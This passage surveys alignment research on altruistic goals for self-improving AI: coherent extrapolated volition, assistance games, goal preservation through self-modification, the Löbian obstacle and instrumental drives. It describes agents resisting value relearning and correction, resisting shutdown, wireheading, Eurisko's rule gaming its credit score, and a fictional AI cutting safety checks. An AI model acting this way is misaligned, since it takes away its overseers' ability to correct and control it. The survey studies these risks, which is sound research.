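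This design handles the smiley-face problem better than any formula that rewards visible happiness, but it measures people's approval, which may not track welfare. Someone looking at a simulated life may misjudge how it would feel to live it. The design includes only humans, with parents answering for small children and no one answering for animals such as pigs. Hibbard concedes that it relies on humanity's collective judgment, which has at times supported slavery, and that it requires close surveillance of everyone.

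Permanently fixed values would also become a burden. Few people today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries, so Hibbard has the agent relearn human values periodically. However, an agent devoted to its current utility function may have reason to resist relearning.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky argued that any list of moral principles would leave something out. If human psychology contained 245 separate drives and a designer gave an AI good copies of only ten, the AI would pursue those ten at the expense of the other 235, for example by restricting people's freedom to keep them safe. The same worry applies to the written statements of values that companies now use to train language models.

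Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out the goal from the people themselves. He starts from the difference between what someone chooses and what they want. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. An AI that knew where the diamond was could find Fred's volition by considering what he would choose if he knew too.

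Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would model what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were, after growing and debating together. It would act where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky measured the quality of an extrapolation in three ways:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
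- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today.

The greater any of these is, the less the AI should do, and it should be more willing to stop things than to start them. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down.

People will not all want the same things. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that the AI should save people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want, and leave them to choose their own pizza toppings. It also considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those preferences, but a helpful agent could offer all three and see which one the person picks, or just make sure the pizza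 isn't poisonous. Either would be more practical than dismissing the preferences as irrational and doing nothing.

Combining wishes can also go badly wrong. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page, crediting Thomas Cederborg, about a system in which people bargain over the outcome and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, failing to agree is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to hand over everything in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky considers this a decisive objection to that method of bargaining.

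*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, describes the proposal as ambiguous to implement and reliant on strong assumptions about how far values converge. Even a coherent result could look alien or undesirable to people now. Yudkowsky expected some of this and compared it to showing the year 2000 to someone from 1800. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome once and accept or reject it. Arbital describes the proposal as too hard for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks.

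An agent built this way is altruistic only if people turn out to be altruistic on reflection. The designer gives up control over the content of the goal to protect against their own moral mistakes.

### A version for all sentient beings

Moret objects that Yudkowsky's version leaves other species dependent on human concern, and proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which includes them directly. The AI would aim at what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. Any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient would count. The AI would extrapolate from models of these beings' minds, without changing the beings themselves. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after such extrapolation, but thinks it would at least want to avoid intense suffering.

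The hardest part is how to count beings that do not yet exist. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. Under Moret's rule, only the beings who exist at a given moment decide what happens next, including who is created, and each new being joins the group once it exists. The existing group would foresee the effect of adding a trillion easily pleased minds and could refuse to create them. If someone did create suffering minds, their wish for relief would count at once.

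Yudkowsky has objected that including animals would bring in strange or violent wishes, such as a predator's wish to hunt. Moret answers that the potential victims' wish not to suffer would count against such wishes and would usually be stronger. How well this works depends on how much weight each volition gets. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one, so if every volition counted equally, whatever extrapolated ants want would outweigh anything humans agree on. Discounting by the probability of sentience and the welfare range would help, but the result would then depend on uncertain estimates of both.

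Moret also warns that a near miss could be worse than a failure with a more modest goal. An AI that cared about digital minds might create many of them and then misjudge what makes them suffer. A sign error could make it maximize the opposite of what everyone wants. People who oppose including animals might react in ways that leave animals worse off. Moret therefore claims only that there are strong reasons in favour of the proposal, and leaves open whether anyone should try to carry it out.

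### A machine that has to learn what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine that is "purely altruistic" in a narrower sense. Its only goal is to satisfy human preferences, and it values its own survival only as a means to that goal. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, it tries to satisfy the preferences people actually have.

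Russell and his colleagues describe the relation between person and machine as an assistance game. Both players try to maximize the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. In one example, Harriet values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ, and her robot, Robbie, knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

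If Harriet makes two paperclips, Robbie's best reply is to make 90 more, which gives her 92θ in total. If she makes one of each, his best reply is 50 of each, which gives her 1 + 50 = 51. She should make two paperclips only when 92θ is more than 51, which means θ is above about 0.55. At θ = 0.52 she slightly prefers paperclips, and on her own she would make two. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each and gets 51 instead of 47.84. She is choosing in order to teach him, and he can learn more from her choice because he knows this.

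The result depends on Harriet playing well. If she values paperclips at $0.30 each but makes two because the wire is nearer that machine, Robbie makes 90 paperclips worth $27 when he could have made 90 staples worth $63. Like the machine that misread Ann, he needs a good account of human error. But as long as he knows he is uncertain, he has a reason to ask before doing anything large, and the more uncertain he is, the more useful the answer is. He may also have reason to let Harriet switch him off, but only under certain conditions.

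An assistance game with one person avoids the problem of combining welfare. With eight billion people, the machine has to weigh their preferences against each other, so the difficulties of choosing weights and a common scale return. Russell's machine also learns nothing about a pig's welfare except how much people care about it. To cover every sentient being, it would have to treat the pig's own behaviour as evidence too.

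### When a better model no longer contains the goal

An agent that improves itself will keep improving its model of the world, and a goal that refers to things in the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as real. Suppose an altruistic agent's function adds up the welfare of "persons", and its first model contains a list of them. If a better model instead describes overlapping brain processes that split, merge and share memories, with no list of persons, the agent no longer has the inputs its function needs.

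De Blanc suggested matching states in the agent's old model to states in its new one by how they change over time, then giving the new states the values of the old states they match. In an invented example, a patient in the old model is either in pain, which lasts into the next day with probability 0.9, or in comfort, which lasts with probability 0.6. The agent values pain at 0 and comfort at 1. The new model has three brain patterns, X, Y and Z. X lasts into the next day with probability 0.9. Y and Z often turn into each other, and a patient in either has a 0.6 chance of still being in Y or Z the next day. X behaves like pain, and Y and Z together behave like comfort, so the agent gives X a value of 0 and Y and Z a value of 1.

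If pain and comfort had both lasted with probability 0.9, the method could not have distinguished them. A wrong match would reverse the values, and the agent would try to cause pain. More detailed models make such exact ties rarer, but they also offer many more ways to match the states. The agent cannot determine from its own function which match its designers would have accepted.

Oesterheld's formula avoids one such crisis because it starts from physics and doesn't assume that the world contains persons. But its physics consists of cells with fixed rules, and Oesterheld acknowledges that someone would have to translate the formula into the laws of our universe. If the agent later discovered different laws, someone would have to translate it again. Hibbard's design is less vulnerable to such discoveries because it asks modelled people questions and uses their answers without needing to understand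 how the model produces them. The agent can replace everything inside the model as long as the new version still predicts people's answers. This protects only beings who can answer questions, so an agent that also cared about shrimp would still have to find their pain in each new model.

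## Keeping the goal intact through self-modification

Even a well-written altruistic utility function does no good if the agent's next version drops it. A self-improving agent may rewrite itself many times, and its designers may not understand the later versions well enough to check them. Much therefore depends on whether the agent would choose to keep the function.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

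*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that a self-modifying agent would usually preserve its goal. If someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people, he will probably refuse it, because he does not want people to die. He judges the pill by his current values, so the fact that he might be content as a killer does not count in its favor. An altruistic agent can reason the same way about a rewrite that would make it indifferent to others. It predicts that it would then help nobody, and its current utility function gives that future a low score.

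Omohundro (2008), in the talk *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, expects a self-improving agent to protect its utility function carefully. A cosmic ray that flips one bit might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them, so the agent would keep several copies of the function in error-correcting codes. If its designers had buried its goals in its program, it would also want to state them clearly, so that later versions could not misread them.

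The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has a definite goal to judge a rewrite by.
- It can predict how the rewrite will affect its later choices.
- It judges the predicted future by its present goal.
- Its goal concerns the world, and not the contents of its own utility function.
- Other agents do not treat it better or worse because of what its function contains.
- Accidents, attackers and owners do not change the function against its will.

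Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, shows how self-modification can go wrong without this kind of foresight. It could write and delete its own rules, and it rated each rule by the discoveries credited to it. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, quotes Lenat's account of a rule that earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rules. Another rule, which called for deleting all machine-made rules because they were terrible, was by luck one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

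### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent's action consists of something it does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its actions based on everything that has happened so far. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay.

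Three kinds of agent calculate the value Q of an action differently:

- Hedonistic: Q = expected value of [u(next) + γ × V(present policy)]
- Ignorant: Q = expected value of [u(now) + γ × V(present policy)]
- Realistic: Q = expected value of [u(now) + γ × V(next policy)]

Here u(now) is the utility function the agent has when it chooses an action, and u(next) is the one that action installs. V is the value of everything that follows, and the agent calculates it by the same method. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present function but overlooks how the change will affect its later behavior. The realistic agent uses its present function and predicts what the changed agent would do.

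Suppose an agent runs a clinic. Its current utility function assigns 0.8 to a day of treating patients and 0.1 to a day of neglecting them, and γ is 0.9. The agent can install a new function that assigns 1 to every day. It would then have no reason to treat anyone, so assume it would neglect the patients from the next day on.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of installing the new one | Choice |
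|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keeps the old one |

Treating patients forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 every day after the change, which adds up to 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on treating patients whichever utility function it installs. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for today and 0.1 for every later day, so it values the change at 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7.

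Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold in general. A hedonistic agent always does best, by its own calculation, to install a utility function that gives everything a perfect score. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and it may be hard for people to stop it. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version it chooses also acts optimally by the original utility function. It can still accept harmless changes, such as code that reaches the same decisions faster. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true of ignorant agents as well.

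The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is hard for an agent rewriting millions of lines of code. It also covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later version might act badly in circumstances the original did not expect. And it does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If the designers forgot to include fish, the agent will resist their attempt to add them, because a version of itself that spent money on fish would do less for the beings it already counts.

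### Learning more without changing the goal

Hibbard recognized that designers have good reason not to fix an agent's values permanently. But Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that most random changes to those values would be even worse than keeping them fixed. The agent therefore needs a way to improve its moral views without leaving itself open to every other change.

An agent can change its behavior without changing its goal. Suppose an agent's utility function counts all pain as bad, and the agent discovers that shrimp feel pain. It will start to protect shrimp, though its utility function hasn't changed. Similarly, Gandhi would stop taking a medicine if he learned it was poisonous. A rough test is whether the earlier version would approve of the new behavior if it knew everything the later version knows. The earlier Gandhi would approve of giving up the medicine, but he would not approve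 of taking a pill that would turn him into a killer, whatever he learned about it.

Whether the agent welcomes new knowledge can depend on where its designers put the uncertainty. Suppose an agent can spend its budget on people, for a gain of 10, or on shrimp, for a gain of 30 multiplied by the weight of a shrimp's welfare. The designers set the weight at 0.1 and plan to have scientists revise it. If the weight is part of the goal, the agent judges the plan by the current weight. A revision to 0.5 would lead it to help the shrimp, which it now values at 3, instead of people, which it values at 10, so it has reason to block the revision.

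Now suppose the goal refers to the shrimp's true weight, and the agent thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely. Without research, it helps people and gains 10, because helping the shrimp has an expected gain of only 9 at the average weight of 0.3. With research, it helps people and gains 10 if the weight is 0.1, or helps the shrimp and gains 15 if it is 0.5. The average is 12.5, so the agent now wants the scientists to do the research. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that if learning alters the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning.

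They describe a similar problem with exploration. An agent that always uses the treatment it believes to be best may never discover a better one, so designers may make it try others at random. The agent expects each random trial to do worse than its preferred treatment, so it may modify itself to stop making them.

This approach works best for facts such as whether shrimp feel pain. It is less clear that an agent could discover whether to maximize total or average welfare. If the designers have written total welfare into the utility function, the agent may understand every argument for average welfare and still have no reason to adopt it. The designers could instead make the goal depend on what people would conclude after reflection, as Yudkowsky proposed.

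### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do, but it cannot predict the exact actions of something smarter than itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces work on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call it Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. One approach is for the agent to prove something general about its successor's actions without predicting each one, for example that none of them will harm anybody.

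Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The case for trusting the successor looks simple:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

Step 2 is the problem, because the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system such as T, which includes basic arithmetic, can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So before the agent can rely on its successor's proof that an action is safe, it must be able to prove for itself that the action is safe. It would have to check all the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a better planner. Adding step 2 to the system as an axiom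 does not help, because if a system assumes that everything it proves is true, Löb's theorem lets it prove any statement, including 0 = 1.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). As a result, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, an agent can trust only a reasoner whose system is strictly weaker than its own. If the agent starts with a system at level 100 and drops one level per rewrite, it can approve only a hundred rewrites, and it can prove less after each one.

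A comment published with *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests a simpler rule. Each agent would require its successor to act only on proofs in T and to pass on the same restriction. The commenter recognizes that the agents could then never improve their logic. The rule also leaves the main problem unsolved, because the agent still needs step 2 to conclude that a successor obeying the rule will be safe.

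One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's partial solutions lets every version use the same formal system but draw weaker conclusions from its successor's proofs. Roughly, each safety claim contains an unspecified number κ. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent concludes only that it is safe for κ − 1. Because κ has no fixed value, the chain of successors does not have to end at a particular generation. But the guarantee still covers only a finite period of unknown length.

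Too much trust causes a different failure, which *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to release a vaccine at some point, and any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either release the vaccine or prove that a later version will. Since it trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the vaccine will be released and leaves the job for tomorrow. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them releases the vaccine. In the paper's logical model, simple designs either allow this mistake or cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. The paper offers only partial solutions.

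*A simple model of the Loebstacle*, a forum post, reproduces the lack of trust in a smaller setting. Each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode, and the best outcome is for all of them to continue. The post proves that agents with one natural design can fail to reach this outcome because they cannot prove that their successors will behave well.

The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* list other ways around the obstacle. An agent could prove that an action is safe up to a fixed depth of reasoning, which avoids the self-reference but fails when the reasoning has to go deeper. It could also assign probabilities to mathematical claims instead of requiring proofs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every self-modification carry a proof of the properties the system must keep, and argues that progress in software verification and language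 models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such a proof could show that a rewrite leaves the utility function's code unchanged, but not that the function describes welfare correctly.

The obstacle is most serious for an agent that insists on certainty. People trust their own future reasoning without proof, and an agent could similarly accept a successor it considers very likely to be safe. The probability it should require depends on how many successors there will be.

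### How small losses add up

If each version independently has probability r of passing the goal on intact, the goal survives n versions with probability rⁿ.

| Retention per version | After 10 versions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A process that looks reliable at each step can therefore fail over a long series. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention that an AI may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophe. For a 99 percent chance of getting through all of them, the risk per change could be no more than about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing could not establish a figure that low, which is the best argument for proofs.

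These percentages are illustrative, and the real rates could be better or worse. Researchers have begun to measure drift in trained models, but those measurements do not give a rate for an agent that redesigns itself. The risks also may not be independent. If every version uses the same flawed test, it could repeatedly miss the same kind of error. But most changes to an agent's code might not affect its goal.

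If each version compares its goal with a stored original and repairs nine out of ten errors, a 1 percent chance of losing the goal per version falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance that the goal survives a hundred versions rises from 37 to 90 percent. But the repair has to happen before the changed version takes over. Once an agent has a different goal, the Gandhi argument applies to that goal, and the agent will refuse to go back. A later version may also interpret the stored original differently. If it has a new model of the mind, for example, it could match the word "pain" to the wrong brain state.

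The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. A version that keeps 99 percent of the function's code could be missing the line that restricts it to sentient beings, or have a misplaced minus sign.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

The Gandhi argument has exceptions even when the agent predicts everything correctly. Omohundro describes three, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the world.

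One exception to the rule that agents keep their goals occurs when the utility function refers to itself. Omohundro's example is an agent that values only the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. This agent does best by replacing its function with zero. An altruistic function does not refer to itself, so this exception does not apply.

An agent might also change its utility function if the function takes up a lot of memory. For example, it might delete a clause about an unlikely Martian invasion to save space. This could happen to an altruist, because a function that covers many kinds of beings may be very long. Suppose a clause about silicon-based creatures takes up memory that could otherwise do 10 units of good. The agent thinks there is one chance in a million that such creatures exist, and that forgetting them would then lose 5 million units. The expected loss is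 5 units, less than the 10 it would gain, so it deletes the clause. If it later meets the creatures, it no longer has any reason to care about them. An altruist could avoid this by using a short general definition of welfare instead of a long list, if anyone can write one.

The remaining case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory. A threat to retaliate often deters no one, because retaliating after an attack only leaves the agent worse off. If the agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and can show others that it has done so, the threat becomes believable. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript on Omohundro's website, presents this as the most interesting of the three cases.

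Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend the idea to promises, negotiations and alliances. An agent should change its function if and only if it expects to be better off, by its present function, as a result. For most agents, they argue, this also requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its function. Keeping the old function and just behaving as the changed agent would does not work against a villain who scans utility functions and shoots anyone who has the wrong one.

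In one example, Alice will cooperate if she expects a reward, but once she has cooperated, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her. If the agent visibly changes its utility function to heavily penalize breaking promises, she can trust it. Such a change can also backfire. If an agent defending a castle cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent is known to lie, they can't tell whether the castle is weak, so they only raid the fields. In bargaining, an agent with a utility function that makes it refuse less than $80 of a $100 prize will usually get $80, but two such agents bargaining with each other will both get nothing.

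Altruists are unusually open to blackmail, because anyone who can hurt a sentient being can threaten them. Suppose a kidnapper will cause 100 units of suffering unless the agent hands over supplies that could do 60 units of good. The agent hands them over, since 60 is less than 100. Now suppose it could instead change its utility function so that it would always refuse, and prove this to everyone. If that cuts the chance of a kidnapping to 10 percent, the expected loss falls from 60 units to 10. An altruist therefore has reason to make the change, although the changed agent will let the hostages suffer if the kidnapper acts anyway.

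A desire for revenge would be a bigger departure, because the agent would value somebody's suffering for its own sake. Its utility function would no longer be altruistic, even if the threat of revenge prevented more suffering than the revenge caused. Hardship could also lead an altruistic agent to accept a bad change to its goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the examples of a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

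A series of bargains that each seem reasonable can lead an agent to work against its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and adopt its goal to avoid a war. Judged by the function that values both products equally, the second agreement is a gain, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, but for the original paperclip maximizer it is nearly the worst possible outcome. An altruistic agent could come to oppose welfare in the same way. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent add a rule against any later change that its original function would reject, though partners may then worry about how firmly it will keep its side of the bargain.

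How much pressure an altruist would face to change its utility function depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far stronger than all others to keep its function, and one with a few powerful rivals to make some changes. Among many equal competitors, an agent might replace almost all of its original function with one that helps it survive. Two altruists with the same impartial function and the same beliefs would have nothing to bargain about, because they would want the same outcomes.

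An agent can make some commitments without changing its final goal. Omohundro suggests that AI systems might show each other their source code, or build a separate agent to carry out an agreement, much as people use an escrow service. An altruistic agent could then make a believable promise and keep its utility function. If it can do this, it has much less reason to change that function.

### Whether intelligence would bring benevolence by itself

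Some writers hope that self-improving machines will become good without careful goal preservation. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the 2011 chapter *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines*, has argued that such machines could surpass people morally as well as intellectually. Waser argued in 2008 that any agent with enough foresight will learn to cooperate, because it will see that ignoring others works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

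Joshua Fox and Shulman replied in 2010 that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Waser answers that many diverse minds work better than one enormous mind, so sociability will eventually win even without threats. But Waser concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and proposes giving machines moral emotions, like guilt and shame in humans, that they cannot edit out. One of these would make every AI unwilling to be without equals. Waser thus relies on designers to build in the right motives, much as Yudkowsky and colleagues do.

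The argument from cooperation also supports only a limited kind of benevolence. An agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so will treat others well as an instrumental goal, and may stop when it no longer needs them. Shrimp and pigs cannot revolt, and people have cooperated with one another for thousands of years while treating many animals terribly. An AI might find diversity useful without having any reason to care about a particular being's pain.

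The orthogonality thesis allows for machines that become kinder as they become more intelligent, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Miller and colleagues challenge a strong version that is meant to hold in every environment. But in the competitive environment they consider, agents converge on goals that help them survive, which is little reassurance for beings that have nothing to offer those agents.

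### Agents that decline to build successors

The difficulty of passing on a goal might slow self-improvement. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) imagines a world in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI that makes paperclips would want more power to get more metal. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that gaining power requires one specialized in doing so. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and have a different goal, so it would keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches it on. It will still build AIs that only do research, because they cannot take anything from it.

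On this view, an AI faces the same problem with its successors that people face with AI. Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could order the specialist to hand over what it gains and then shut down. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished, so it might keep gathering power.

Gans also notes that the result depends most on the assumption that an AI cannot improve itself directly while committing its later self to the same goal. An AI that can do this has no rival to fear, so the argument fails. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is such an AI, as long as it can predict the effects of its changes. As methods for preserving goals improve, this restraint on self-improvement will weaken for both harmful and altruistic agents.

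*Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 2026, replies to arguments of this kind. Frmsaul thinks it quite possible that AIs will refuse to build successors because they cannot align them (give them the intended goals), but can also easily imagine AIs going ahead, even if people find alignment very hard. One reason is that machine values may be "wider" than human ones. People would regard a future as dystopian if it had everything they care about except one thing, for example if everyone seemed happy but nobody had any experiences. A machine with wider values might be satisfied with a successor whose goals were only roughly like its own.

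An altruistic agent would probably have narrow values in this sense. If its successor filled the world with machines that acted cheerful but felt nothing, the result would be worth nothing under the altruist's utility function, whereas slightly bent paperclips might still satisfy a paperclip maker. The altruist would then have more reason to hold back from modifying itself than an agent with less demanding goals, though it would still have to weigh that risk against the good a more capable successor could do.

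An agent with rivals could lose ground if it delays improving itself. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* tells a fictional story about an AI whose competitors are recklessly testing improved versions of themselves. The AI calculates that it will fall behind permanently unless it releases its own successor within two hours, so it runs a shortened set of safety checks and hopes they are enough. A real altruistic agent could face the same choice if it expected the winner to care about nobody.

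## Estimating what self-improvement adds

An agent that could improve itself has to weigh the extra good it would do afterwards against the time the change takes and the risk of losing its goal. Part of this comparison is simple arithmetic. The size of the gain is harder to estimate, although researchers have recently measured something close to it inside an AI company.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to improve

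Omohundro begins by noting that anything an agent does, whether thinking or building, requires space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). An agent with more of these can usually get more of what it wants, and one that wastes less can get more from the same supply. He derives four instrumental goals, which he calls drives, that almost any final goal supports: efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity, meaning the search for new ways to reach the goal. For example, a chess program whose designers never thought about survival would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

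The efficiency drive gives the most direct reason for self-improvement. Omohundro illustrates it with the design of a body. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly larger lungs, the designer should move space from the lungs to the heart until a little extra space would do equal good in either place. An altruistic agent could apply the same rule to its code, memory and time. It should spend an hour improving itself instead of helping people whenever the improvement will eventually do more good than that hour of help.

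Evolution also improves animals, but only in response to situations that have occurred. Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. If every bird lived among shiny bumpers, natural selection would soon favor those that ignored them. A self-improving agent can look for such weaknesses in advance. An altruistic one might notice that it would mishandle a kind of epidemic that has never happened, and fix the fault before anyone fell ill.

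An altruistic agent therefore needs no separate drive to improve itself, because greater ability helps it achieve its goal, just as it would with any other open-ended goal. An agent that only wants to cure one person's headache gains nothing from having more ability than that takes, but one that cares about all sentient beings will rarely run out of ways to help. If the altruistic agent's utility function has a cap, the gain from self-improvement shrinks as total welfare approaches the cap.

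### A model of agents that gather resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each, and the resources it has put there determine which actions are possible. Technology can count as a resource. The agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states:

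U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and one of its best overall plans leaves enough resources idle to carry it out. By the first theorem, at least one best plan then extracts resources from that region. By the second, every best plan does so if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. The region contributes the same value whatever happens to it, so a plan that leaves it alone does worse overall. By the third, an agent that cares a little about the region will still extract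 the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

In a hypothetical example, an altruistic agent can do 50 units of good on an inhabited planet with the resources it has, or 80 if it first covers a lifeless moon with solar panels, so it covers the moon. If a small colony lives on the moon, and the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the colony is 20 units, the gain of 30 is still larger and the theorem still applies. If the difference is 40 units, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do.

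Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If it is indifferent to a region, and the other regions start with enough 0s, it destroys all the bits there or all but one. It also changes a region it cares about, destroying bits or setting them to 1 until at most one 0 is left.

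The theorems are about acquiring resources and fit self-improvement less well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they can represent it "only crudely", for example with an agent whose actions take effect once every hundred turns until it obtains a resource that lets it act more often. Extra resources can never hurt an agent in their model, but a rewrite can make an agent lose its goal. The model also counts only the final state of the universe, so it doesn't penalize delay, whereas an altruistic agent has to count what happens to people while it improves itself.

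### Weighing the gain against the risk

A small calculation with invented numbers includes both drawbacks. An agent has 100 periods in which to act and does 1 unit of good in each, for a total of 100. It could instead spend the first 10 periods doubling its ability and then do 2 units in each of the remaining 90, for a total of 180. If nothing could go wrong, it should make the change.

Now let p be the probability that the agent still has its goal afterwards. If an agent that has lost the goal does neither good nor harm, the change pays when

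180p > 100

which means that p must be above 0.56. But a more capable agent with a different goal might do harm. If it does as much harm as it would have done good, the lost goal yields −180, and the condition becomes

180p − 180(1 − p) > 100

The agent should then make the change only if p is above 0.78. At p = 0.7, it should make the change if losing its goal would only waste its effort, but not if losing its goal would turn it against the beings it meant to help.

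More testing can make the change worthwhile. Suppose five more periods of checking would raise p from 0.7 to 0.9. The agent would then have 85 periods left and would do 170 units of good if it kept its goal. Even if losing the goal would lead to equal harm, the expected total is 0.9 × 170 − 0.1 × 170 = 136, compared with 100 for staying as it is and 72 for making the change without the extra checks.

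The calculation assumes that an agent that loses its goal never regains it. If people noticed the reversed goal after ten periods and restored the old one without further loss, the agent would do 20 units of harm and then 160 of good. That is a net 140 units of good, more than the 100 it would have achieved without improving. A riskier improvement can therefore be worthwhile if people can correct the agent, as long as it does not resist correction once its goal has changed.

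### Recursion and diminishing returns

A second doubling brings the agent to four times its original ability. If this doubling also takes ten periods, the agent has 80 left and does 320 units of good. If the first doubling made the agent better at improving itself, the second might take only five periods, so the agent has 85 left and does 340 units. Improvement can also become harder, because the agent finds the easy changes first. The table also includes a case where each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

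| Doublings | Each takes 10 periods | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes twice as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Two | 320 | 340 | 280 |
| Three | 560 | 660 | 240 |

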